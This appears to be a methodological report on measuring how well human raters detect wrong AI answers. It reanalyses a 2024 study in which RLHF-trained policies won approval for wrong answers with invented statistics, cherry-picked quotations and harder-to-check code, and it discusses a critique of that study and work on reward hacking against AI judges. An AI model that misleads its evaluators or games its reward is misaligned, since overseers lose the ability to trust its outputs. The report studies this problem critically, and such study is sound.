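It would be wrong to conclude that raters' skill hardly matters when they judge a model's answers. In the one-cue model from earlier in this report, weak cues hide differences between judges. Suppose the answer variance is 1, and one judge has a noise variance of 1 while a more careful judge has 0.25. With neutral cutoffs, their scores would be:

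| Difference in mean cue between true and false | Noisier judge | More careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% correct | 55% correct |
| 2 | 76% correct | 81% correct |

When the cue is almost useless, even a careful judge does little better than chance. Raters who check programs or arguments usually have more evidence, so differences in skill can have a larger effect. The meta-analysis also compared judges with one another rather than tracking each judge over time. If every rater in a panel became equally tired, d′ would fall, but the differences between raters would not increase.

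### Weak cues or wrong cues

People could be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because no cue is very informative. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to compare these explanations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed this model to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly by using visible cues. In the simplified form that Hartwig and Bond use, its equation is:

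r_acc = R_Dec × R_Per × G

- r_acc is accuracy, measured as the correlation between whether a speaker lied and how deceptive the judges thought the speaker was.
- R_Dec is the correlation between actual lying and the best prediction of it from the measured cues. It shows how informative the cues are, and calculating it requires no judges.
- R_Per is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the best prediction of those verdicts from the same cues. It shows how consistently the cues account for what judges decide.
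- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the cues that judges use are also the ones that indicate lying.

Combining results from many studies, Hartwig and Bond obtained:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest factor is R_Dec, the informativeness of the cues. If judges matched their use of cues to the truth perfectly (G = 1), accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If the cues were as informative as those in 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, where R_Dec averages 0.80, accuracy would rise to 0.47. Actual accuracy in those studies averaged 0.56.

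The value of 0.93 for G is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers. The full lens model equation has a second term for the correlation between the variation in lying that the measured cues don't predict and the variation in verdicts that they don't predict. Such a correlation would arise if judges picked up useful cues that the researchers had not measured. Hartwig and Bond assumed it was zero because no study had reported it. A correlation of only 0.1 would lower G to about 0.61.

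Other evidence in the paper does not depend on that assumption. Across 57 cues, those more closely related to lying also tended to be more closely related to being judged a liar (correlation 0.59). In studies that measured both relationships for the same speakers, the correlation averaged 0.72. But the cues were weak, with an average strength of relationship of 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with the judges' verdicts.

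People were also poor at reporting which cues they used. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact. Yet eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judgments of lying, much weaker than the −0.59 for seeming competent. A study of AI answers should therefore infer which cues raters use from their verdicts rather than from their own reports.

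### Applying the lens model to a fall in d′

The lens model can distinguish explanations that d′ cannot, if the researcher measures the right cues. The table applies it to the three invented cases from the section on why d′ describes raters and answers together. Here raters judge whether an answer is correct instead of whether someone is lying, and they score each answer on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Half of the answers are correct.

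| | R_Dec | R_Per | G | r_acc | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Case A: the cue becomes less informative | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Case B: raters become noisier | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Case C: the evidence moves to a cue that raters ignore | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

In Case A, the cue loses validity while the raters use it as before, so R_Dec falls from 0.71 to 0.45 and accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

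R_Per also falls slightly in Case A, from 0.82 to 0.75, even though the raters have not changed. The answers now vary less on the cue, so the raters' random errors account for a larger share of the variation in their scores. To test whether raters have changed how they use a cue, a researcher should compare two things before and after training: how much the raters' scores rise for each unit of the cue, and how much scatter remains. Both stay the same in Cases A and C, but the scatter increases in Case B.

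G can also fall without any change in the raters, as in Case C. If the researcher measured only layout, the cue those raters rely on, Case C would look like Case A, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the answers as a whole contained less evidence of error. Software can easily count words or hedging phrases, but an expert may have to read the program to find a cue that reveals a subtle bug.

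### Speakers and their individual messages

The 2008 meta-analysis suggested that some people are much easier to read than others. But earlier studies had not separated the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message, so a speaker might have seemed easy to read because of one unconvincing lie. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, used several messages from each speaker and analysed more than 45,000 judgments.

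Differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in whether a judgment was correct. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01%, and the data did not support the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker. The same person could tell a convincing lie and an unconvincing one. Judges differed in how readily they called a message a lie, which explained 12% of the variation in verdicts, and they differed especially in how confident they were.

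Most of the 21%, 16.8 percentage points, came from whether the message was true or false. People who tend to believe what they hear will be right about more truths than lies, even if their d′ is zero, so the 21% is not simply a measure of how much messages differ in difficulty. Everything else that made one message easier to judge than another accounts for only about 4 points.

In a study of preference training, the policy corresponds to the speaker, and each answer corresponds to a message. A low d′ on a few answers may therefore reflect those particular answers rather than a general tendency of the policy. Volz and colleagues recommend separating speakers from messages when developing and testing theories. The equivalent here is to collect many answers from each policy and, where possible, to train more than one policy with the same method.

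### Where the comparison with lying breaks down

Lie-detection research shows that people detect lies poorly when cues are weak, even if they use those cues sensibly, but it cannot show that preference training weakens cues. Speakers in these experiments tell a few lies because a researcher asks them to, whereas a policy produces thousands of answers during training, and each update makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

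Lie-catchers in the standard experiment also cannot check a statement, whereas a rater can run a program, redo a sum or look up a sentence in the source. These checks can reveal an error however confident the answer sounds, so time, tools and skill should matter more to a rater than to someone watching a recording.

A model can give a wrong answer without lying. Some cues to lying, such as a higher voice, come from the strain of deceiving someone and have no clear counterpart in a model's text.

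## A published case: the 2024 study of raters before and after RLHF

In September 2024 Wen and colleagues released a study in which people judged a language model's answers to reading questions and programming problems before and after the model went through RLHF. The raters approved many more of the wrong answers from the trained model, although it was hardly any more accurate. The study appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. A critique in the conference's 2026 blog track reported that the training for the reading task had left out most of the text the questions were about.

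### Tasks and rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy chose one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests.

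Both policies began as small open models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first trained them to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, the task-specific reward came from a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments like the policy's. Those people had worked without a time limit.
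- The general reward, also for reading, came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two models gave the better answer.
- For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The policy therefore earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the official suite.

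The programming reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

### How the raters worked

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers kept the 35 who did well enough, dropping in particular those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. They removed people who were careless or whose explanations looked like ChatGPT's, and they disabled copying in the programming interface so that raters could not paste code into a chatbot.

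Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so they could search the text but not read all of it. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted 75 and 100% as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection.

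Raters earned $3 for a reading judgment if it was right and $1.50 otherwise. A correct programming judgment earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at the middle level, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at the middle level. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program works would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The pay was the same for both policies, so pay alone can't explain a difference between them.

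### The published rates

The raters judged both policies' answers to 250 questions per task. Both policies were right on about 100 of these questions, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. F is calculated from the questions that both policies got wrong. Because these questions are the same before and after training, the rise in F can't come from training having removed the easier questions from the later average.

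| Reward | F before | F after | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change in approval rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 |

According to the abstract, F rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the reading figure is for the task-specific reward.

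The study took 150 hours of human work, enough for about one judgment per answer. If each of the 100 or so wrong answers received one independent judgment, the 95% confidence intervals for the rise in F would be about 11 to 38 points with the task-specific reward, 10 to 37 with the general reward and 5 to 32 in programming. All three rises are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain. The results also depend on which questions were sampled. The starting policy was the same in both reading comparisons, but matching selected different questions for each, and raters approved 41.0% of the policy's wrong answers in one and 46.7% in the other.

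### What the rates imply about d′

Wen and colleagues report neither d′ nor H. Readers cannot reliably calculate H from F and the error rate, even by assuming that half of the answers were correct, because the two figures come from differently weighted samples. F covers only the matched wrong answers. The error rate covers all 250 questions, reweighted so that matched and unmatched questions count as much as they do in the full data.

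An invented example shows how far off the result could be. Raters approve 70% of all correct answers, 50% of wrong answers on matched problems and 30% of wrong answers on unmatched problems. Half of all answers are wrong, and 40% of the wrong answers are on unmatched problems. The overall F is then 0.42 and the error rate is 36%. Someone who combined that error rate with the matched F of 0.50 would infer an H of 0.78 and a d′ of 0.77. The actual d′ is 0.52 on matched problems and 0.73 overall.

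The approval and error rates do share the same weights, so we can use them together. Each extra approval of a wrong answer adds one error, and each extra approval of a correct answer removes one. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all of the additional approvals went to wrong programs. The same arithmetic for all three rewards gives these changes, in percentage points of all answers:

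| Reward | Approved wrong answers | Approved correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general | +8 | +1 |
| Programming | +14 | 0 |

This assumes that the share of correct answers stayed the same, and Wen and colleagues found that it barely rose. A 2-point rise would lower the figures for wrong answers by 1 point and raise those for correct answers by 1 point.

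Greater leniency alone would also have raised the approval rate for correct answers. That rate hardly rose for two of the rewards and fell for the third, so d′ on the full sample probably fell in all three comparisons. Calculating the size of each drop would require the exact approval and correctness rates, but the paper shows these in a chart.

With the task-specific reward, d′ may have become negative. The starting policy was right about 52% of the time, and training barely changed that. When about half of the answers are correct, raters who can't tell correct from wrong misjudge about half of them, however lenient they are. An error rate of 58.5% therefore suggests that raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones, which neither random carelessness nor leniency can produce. But with 250 judgments the margin of error is at least 6 points either way, so the true error rate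 may have been only slightly above half.

### Whether the raters changed

The design rules out several explanations that involve the raters. Wen and colleagues assigned questions to raters at random and did not tell them which policy had written an answer. No rater saw the same question twice. The researchers also compared each rater's error rate on the two policies, so the result doesn't depend on different people having judged the old and new answers.

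Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few easily misled raters can't account for the averages. Paired t-tests on the size of the rise gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. Each rater's error rate is a rough estimate, though, because dividing 250 answers among 35 raters leaves each person with about seven per policy. Some raters were probably missing from the general-reward comparison, since 26 of 35 is 74% and 27 of 35 is 77%, and neither matches the reported 76%.

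These tests show that the rise was widespread, but not why it happened. A panel that had become tired or careless between two waves would also have higher error rates for most of its members.

Wen and colleagues considered whether raters had made less effort. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This counts against the idea that raters had started to approve programs without checking them. The evidence is weaker for reading, where raters used the full three minutes for both policies, so the time spent can't show whether they worked less carefully.

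The paper does not report whether raters judged the two policies' answers in the same period, and randomly assigning answers to raters does not control for when they were judged. A footnote mentions that the researchers focused on a different set of questions earlier in the study and later reweighted the data, so the work may have had more than one stage. The study had no anchor set or fresh panel. If raters judged most of the starting policy's answers first, practice, fatigue or drift could have affected the comparison. If the researchers kept timestamps, a partial check would still be possible by testing whether raters' error rates on a single policy's answers rose over time.

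Wen and colleagues' claim that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate therefore goes further than their study design supports. A general decline in the raters' ability is possible, but it is not the most likely explanation. It would have had to raise approvals of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points in two separate panels while effort held steady, and there is direct evidence that the answers had changed.

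### How the answers changed

Some of that evidence doesn't depend on the raters or their level of fatigue, because software can measure it. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, the small named units that divide a program into readable parts. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program's branches and loops.

Raters' comments suggest why this mattered. Many began by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program looked at the two previous customers without first checking that they existed, and raters spotted this at once. The trained policy's program included the check but was still wrong. Raters approved it after it passed all five tests they wrote.

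Such programs were sometimes closer to correct than the starting policy's and sometimes further from it. In two of the paper's examples, the trained policy's program passed a smaller share of the official tests (26.8% compared with 58.3% in the example above, and 32.6% compared with 58.1% in another). In two others, it passed a larger share (26.8% compared with none, and 44.7% compared with 34.2%), so partial progress could explain why raters found it more convincing. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which pattern was more common.

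In the reading task, both policies invented evidence, but the trained policy did so more convincingly. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The starting policy argued for the wrong option in general terms. The trained policy supported the same option with made-up economic statistics, which a rater gave as a reason for agreeing. Raters sometimes found the starting policy's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, and in one case a rater noticed that some of them supported the other option. The trained policy also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour its answer, which could persuade even a rater who looked them up.

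Raters' confidence rose too. After the model was trained, they reported 100% confidence on more of the wrong arguments. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

The programming data would also support a stricter check. For each problem, raters wrote some tests while judging the old program and others while judging the new one. Running all of these tests on both programs would be a kind of frozen judge. If the new wrong programs pass even the tests written for the old ones, the programs have become harder to catch. If they pass only the tests written for them, the raters may have been writing weaker tests. The paper does not report this comparison. It also does not give F separately for different kinds of error, so we can't tell how much of the rise in F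 comes from better-disguised errors and how much from a shift towards subtler ones.

### The policy trained on correctness

On a random sample of 160 of the 250 questions, Wen and colleagues also tested policies they had rewarded for being correct. These policies became more accurate, so the learning method worked. Raters' approval rose only slightly or fell, and F rose much less than after training on the imperfect rewards.

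On the reading task, a lower F shows that raters withheld approval, not that they recognised the errors. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments. Raters found the policy's arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as rejection. This uncertainty would have lowered H as well.

The programming comparison is stronger because raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. If the same people judged these programs at the same time as the others or later, it would be hard to argue that they had lost their skill, but the paper doesn't give the order of the judgments.

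### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and reran part of the training. They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their trained policies chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

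Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one to at most its first 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. According to GPT-4o, 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this, since with the full text it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly.

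The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. A reward model without the story can favour arguments that sound right, but it can't check a quotation or whether the story supports the answer. The policy usually couldn't work out the answer, and nothing in the reward would have indicated when it was right, but it could still get a higher reward by arguing better.

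To test this, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with three changes. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

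A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and that did not happen in this run either. This undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original training. The new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, but the study did not test those two changes separately. The definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured, since a policy can become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat.

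The critique covers programming more briefly. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. This would be another explanation for the missing helper functions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such problems accounted for most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming policy.

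### The authors' reply

The original researchers replied in a longer online version of the critique. They say they built the flaws into the reward deliberately, to imitate imperfect human supervision. People with little time can't check a long article, so the reward model didn't see the article either. They add that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off long texts, and that while the leading laboratories may be able to avoid this, many other companies can't. They also say they never instructed the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or directly rewarded it for deceiving people, so any misleading of the human raters was unintended. They call the study a "model organism", a term for a system that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it.

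The reward model is only partly comparable to hurried people, because the raters in the study could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues note that in the earlier experiments cited as a precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with work that induces misleading behaviour through unusual methods. The paper does not discuss the shortened stories. An appendix table of training data lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The authors accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw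 the line in different places.

### Two separate questions

The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF produces answers like these. The critique has little bearing on whether these answers were harder for these raters to judge. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The raters had the passage, the reference labels came from people who had read it without a time limit, and F rose on questions that both policies got wrong. A fault in the training can explain why the policy wrote more persuasive arguments for wrong answers, but it doesn't make the flaws in those arguments easier to spot.

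If anything, the critique strengthens the case that the answers changed, because it describes a training process in which persuasiveness was nearly the only thing the policy could improve. It may also explain why the reading raters did so poorly from the start. A policy that picks B almost regardless of the question writes its correct and wrong answers in the same way, so the style of an argument gives little sign of whether it is right. But that was already largely true before training, so it can't explain the fall.

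Nobody has yet shown the repaired policy's answers to human raters. The policy is now wrong on 28% of questions instead of about half, and the remaining errors could be easier or harder to catch than the original ones. If raters approved a larger share of them than of the starting policy's errors on the same questions, the reading result would hold under more realistic training. If not, it would apply mainly to training in which neither the policy nor the reward model has the information it needs.

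Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had already helped write *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied that incentive by training models on simulated user feedback. In their critique, Chandna and colleagues question how much the incentive affects models in standard training, where the feedback comes from paid annotators.

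A newer experiment shows that a policy can learn to get wrong answers accepted even when the judge has the same information as the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a frozen judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both models saw the whole problem, and neither saw the reference answer. The policy's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less.

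Kenton and colleagues measured that correspondence with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the approval table. Unlike d′, it also depends on the judge's cutoff and on how many answers are correct, so the decline isn't only a loss of sensitivity. When they also trained the policy to criticise solutions and let the judge read a short critique before its verdict, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with critiques and 72.6% without them, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded for correct answers.

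The judge was an AI, not a panel of people, so the result supports the mechanism Wen and colleagues proposed but not their figures. The judge was also weaker than the policy it supervised, unlike the much larger frozen judge that held up in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment.

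## How to word and report a fall in sensitivity

Wen and colleagues describe their result in two ways. In the abstract, they write that RLHF "makes the model harder to evaluate", which implies that the answers changed. In the results, they use the heading "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate", which implies that the raters changed.

A reader of the first wording would expect that the raters could still judge the old policy's answers as well as before, while a reader of the second would expect them to do worse on those answers too.

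Wen and colleagues use the same rise in F to support "harder to evaluate" in the abstract and the statement that the raters "become worse at evaluating" in the introduction. The design favours the first wording, because there is direct evidence that the answers changed, but the study didn't use an anchor set or a fresh panel to test whether the raters had changed.

The second wording also generalizes about "RLHF" and "humans" in the present tense, based on three trained policies and 45 raters. Linguists call such statements generics, and *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* says they convey stable, enduring qualities. A reader could easily take "weakens humans' ability" to mean a lasting loss.

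Reporting a result in the past tense is an easy way to narrow the claim, and it doesn't seem to make the claim less believable. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two chatbots 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine, written in the present tense ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than present-tense ones on a five-point scale of how widely a conclusion applies. They scored 0.05 points higher for credibility, whereas hedged versions scored 0.14 points lower. Laypeople also read the present-tense conclusions more broadly than most scientists did, so a researcher who means "in our study" may not realise how much more broadly readers take the claim.

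### What each claim needs

The model sentences below come from an invented study in which 40 programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| d′ was lower on the new answers | H and F for both policies, equally reliable reference labels, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | "The raters' d′ was 1.41 on the old policy's programs and 0.71 on the new policy's." |
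| The new answers were harder for these raters | The same raters judging both policies' answers, blind, at random and in the same sessions, plus a fresh panel if the raters already knew the new policy | "With ten minutes per program, the same 40 programmers were worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones when the new policy had written them." |
| The wrong answers became more convincing | The evidence for the row above, plus a higher F on matched problems and within each kind of error | "On problems that both policies got wrong, raters approved more of the new policy's programs, even when the bug was of the same kind." |
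| The raters became less able | A lower d′ on an anchor set that includes subtle errors, under the same conditions, or a worse result than a comparable fresh panel on the same answers | "On the same 400 programs, the panel's d′ fell from 1.41 in March to 0.90 in June." |
| The cause is unresolved | A lower d′, with no anchors or fresh panel, or with results too imprecise to separate the causes | "d′ was lower in June, when the panel judged only new programs. We can't tell how much of the fall came from the programs and how much from the panel." |

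Several of these claims can be true together. The answers may have become harder to judge while the raters also got worse. A paper should then make both claims and estimate the size of each effect. The claim about convincing answers can also hold when d′ hasn't fallen, because H may have risen along with F.

The result from Wen and colleagues comes close to meeting the second row, but the timing of the judgments is unknown. It meets only part of the third row because the paper doesn't break F down by kind of error. For this result, "more convincing" can only mean that raters approved more of the wrong answers, not that the policy had learned to disguise the same mistakes.

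Medical reviewers ask similar questions when a study compares two tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for finding bias in such comparisons. Its questions include whether patients received both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. A reviewer of a rater study can ask the same questions about the two policies.

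### Three sentences rewritten

The first sentence to fix is in the introduction by Wen and colleagues, who write that raters "become worse at evaluating" because their false positive rate rose by 24% in the reading task. That rate also rises when raters become more lenient, and "become" implies that the raters changed over time. A more careful version would be: "Raters approved 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 41% of the starting policy's wrong answers to the same questions." This also avoids "24%", which could be read as a relative increase instead of a rise in percentage points.

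The heading about humans' ability can make the same point more narrowly: "With three minutes per answer, 35 screened raters misjudged more of the reading answers after RLHF." Kirchner and colleagues come closer to this wording in their summary. They write that training for correctness produces solutions "that are difficult for humans to evaluate", and elsewhere they describe these humans as "time-constrained".

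The third sentence comes from a study of people who worked in text chats with teammates, some of whom were AI agents. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, begin with the possibility that such agents are "weakening people's ability to infer who is human". The 786 participants had a very low d′ for telling AI teammates from human ones, 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). But the study has no earlier measurement and no comparison with less fluent agents, so it can't show that this ability weakened. A computer classifier could tell the two kinds of teammate apart from their conversations with high accuracy, so I would also be wrong to write that AI messages had become indistinguishable from human ones.

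A sentence that fits the data is "After a short group chat, participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, if at all, although the messages contained cues that a classifier could use."

### How medicine handles the same problem

Under the spectrum effect described earlier, a medical test's sensitivity (hit rate) and specificity (correct-rejection rate) both vary with the patients tested. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, in an early account of diagnostic reasoning, assumed that the two rates depend on the disease and not on the population. The usual definition of sensitivity still does not settle whether it depends on the population, because it refers to "individuals who have the disease" without specifying which ones.

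Sensitivity depends on the cases being tested as well as on the test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which introduces the current 30-item version of the main reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, states that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which exercise tests for coronary artery disease detected 39% of cases with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. If a hospital's patients shifted from three-vessel to single-vessel disease, the measured sensitivity would fall by almost half without any deterioration in the test.

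A rater study resembles a study of a medical test, with the panel as the test, the answers as the patients and errors as the disease. Medical sensitivity then corresponds to the share of wrong answers that raters reject, 1 − F, and blatant errors correspond to advanced disease. Cohen and colleagues note that a disease-free group usually produces fewer false positives when its members are healthier. Similarly, raters should mistakenly reject fewer correct answers when those answers are clearly explained.

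Doctors first called this variation "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is real. Their example is a pregnancy test that looks better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. Both results are correct, but it would be a mistake to apply the clinic's figure to the community. The gap can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them.

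Lunet and colleagues' study of stomach infections in Portugal and Mozambique is a good model for wording. In their conclusion, they name the test and both groups of patients, and they report the lower sensitivity in Mozambique separately from its likely cause, which they introduce with "may". They don't write that the pathologists' ability had weakened.

The comparison with a blood test is limited because raters can get tired or come to trust the model. A paper that cites the spectrum effect still has to show that its raters didn't change.

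### What to report beside d′

STARD has an extension for AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published with 36 colleagues. It covers studies in which AI is part of the test. In a rater study people are the test, so the original list is the closer model. Adapted to raters and answers, it suggests reporting the following:

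- Where the answers came from. This includes the model, the reward, the prompts, how the researchers chose the questions, and what information the policy and the reward model received. The dispute over the missing stories shows why "after RLHF" isn't enough. A paper should also count the correct and wrong answers and the errors of each kind, as STARD asks for the distribution of disease severity.
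- How reliable the reference labels are for each policy separately. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a language model confirmed 27 of an automatic scorer's 34 positive verdicts in one experimental condition (79%) and 28 of 29 in another (97%). The counts are small, but an average over all conditions would have hidden the difference. If a label problem remains, the paper should give its likely direction. Lunet and colleagues do this when they explain that infections missed by their reference test would have made the true gap wider.
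- Who the raters were, how the researchers recruited, screened and trained them, how much they had already seen of each policy, and how many dropped out.
- The time limit, tools, instructions and pay, along with the dates on which raters judged each policy's answers.
- All four counts of the approval table for each policy. Cohen and colleagues want numbers instead of percentages alone because authors quite often miscalculate the rates. With the counts, a reader can also work out measures that the authors left out. One of their examples tests whether pain when driving over speed bumps indicates appendicitis. It did hurt for 33 of 34 patients with appendicitis and 21 of 30 without, so H is 0.97, F is 0.70 and d′ is about 1.4.
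- What happened to "unsure" verdicts. In the study of AI teammates, 16% of the judgments were "not sure", and Yan and colleagues counted them as not identifying an AI. Leaving them out also gives a d′ of about 0.12, so the choice made little difference there. It could matter more if one policy's answers left raters unsure far more often.
- The anchor results for each wave, with H, F, an interval for the change in d′, and the share of anchors with subtle errors.
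- Which analyses the researchers planned before they saw the data. A breakdown by kind of error is much less convincing if they tried several sets of categories first.

An interval for d′ needs an explanation of which variation it covers. Resampling only the raters shows how much d′ might vary if other people judged the same answers, and resampling only the answers shows how much it might vary if the same people judged different answers. A claim about similar raters and similar answers requires resampling both. Even then, the interval covers only the policy that the researchers trained, and a second training run with the same reward might produce answers that are easier or harder to judge.

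Results for individual raters need particular care. Yan and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant and concluded that people were uniformly poor at spotting AI. But the 786 participants made only two judgments each (1,572 in total), which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

It also helps to report the ratio H/F, which is the factor by which an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. Medicine calls it the positive likelihood ratio. In the invented example where d′ falls from 1.41 to 0.71, the ratio drops from 3.2 to 1.5. If half of the answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 76% to 60%. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the word "bias" for variation that changes likelihood ratios, because a test result means something different for different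 patients only when those ratios change.

A list like this won't fix much by itself. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, diagnostic studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items from the STARD checklist after its first version came out in 2003. Reviewers will probably have to ask for the missing information.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

One objection to such careful wording is that it doesn't matter whether the raters or the answers changed, because human oversight got weaker either way, and that is what people worried about AI need to know.

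Someone deciding today whether to rely on an approval needs H, F and the share of correct answers, and can ignore the history. But a fall in d′ doesn't always mean weaker oversight. d′ fell in the earlier example where training removed only easy errors, yet approvals became more reliable.

The distinction matters most to whoever has to fix the problem. In the one-cue model, Case A halved d′ by making wrong answers more convincing. Even raters who read those answers with no random error would reach a d′ of only 1.0, below the original 1.41, so rest and greater care can't restore it. Case B halved d′ by making the raters noisier. Returning them to their original working conditions restores d′ completely, but a developer who tried to restore it by retraining the policy would have to double the gap between correct and wrong answers.

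| What changed | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|
| Raters are tired or rushed | Breaks, shorter sessions, the original time limit |
| Raters approve answers without checking | Planted errors with prompt feedback |
| Raters have lost a skill | Practice with feedback, or new raters |
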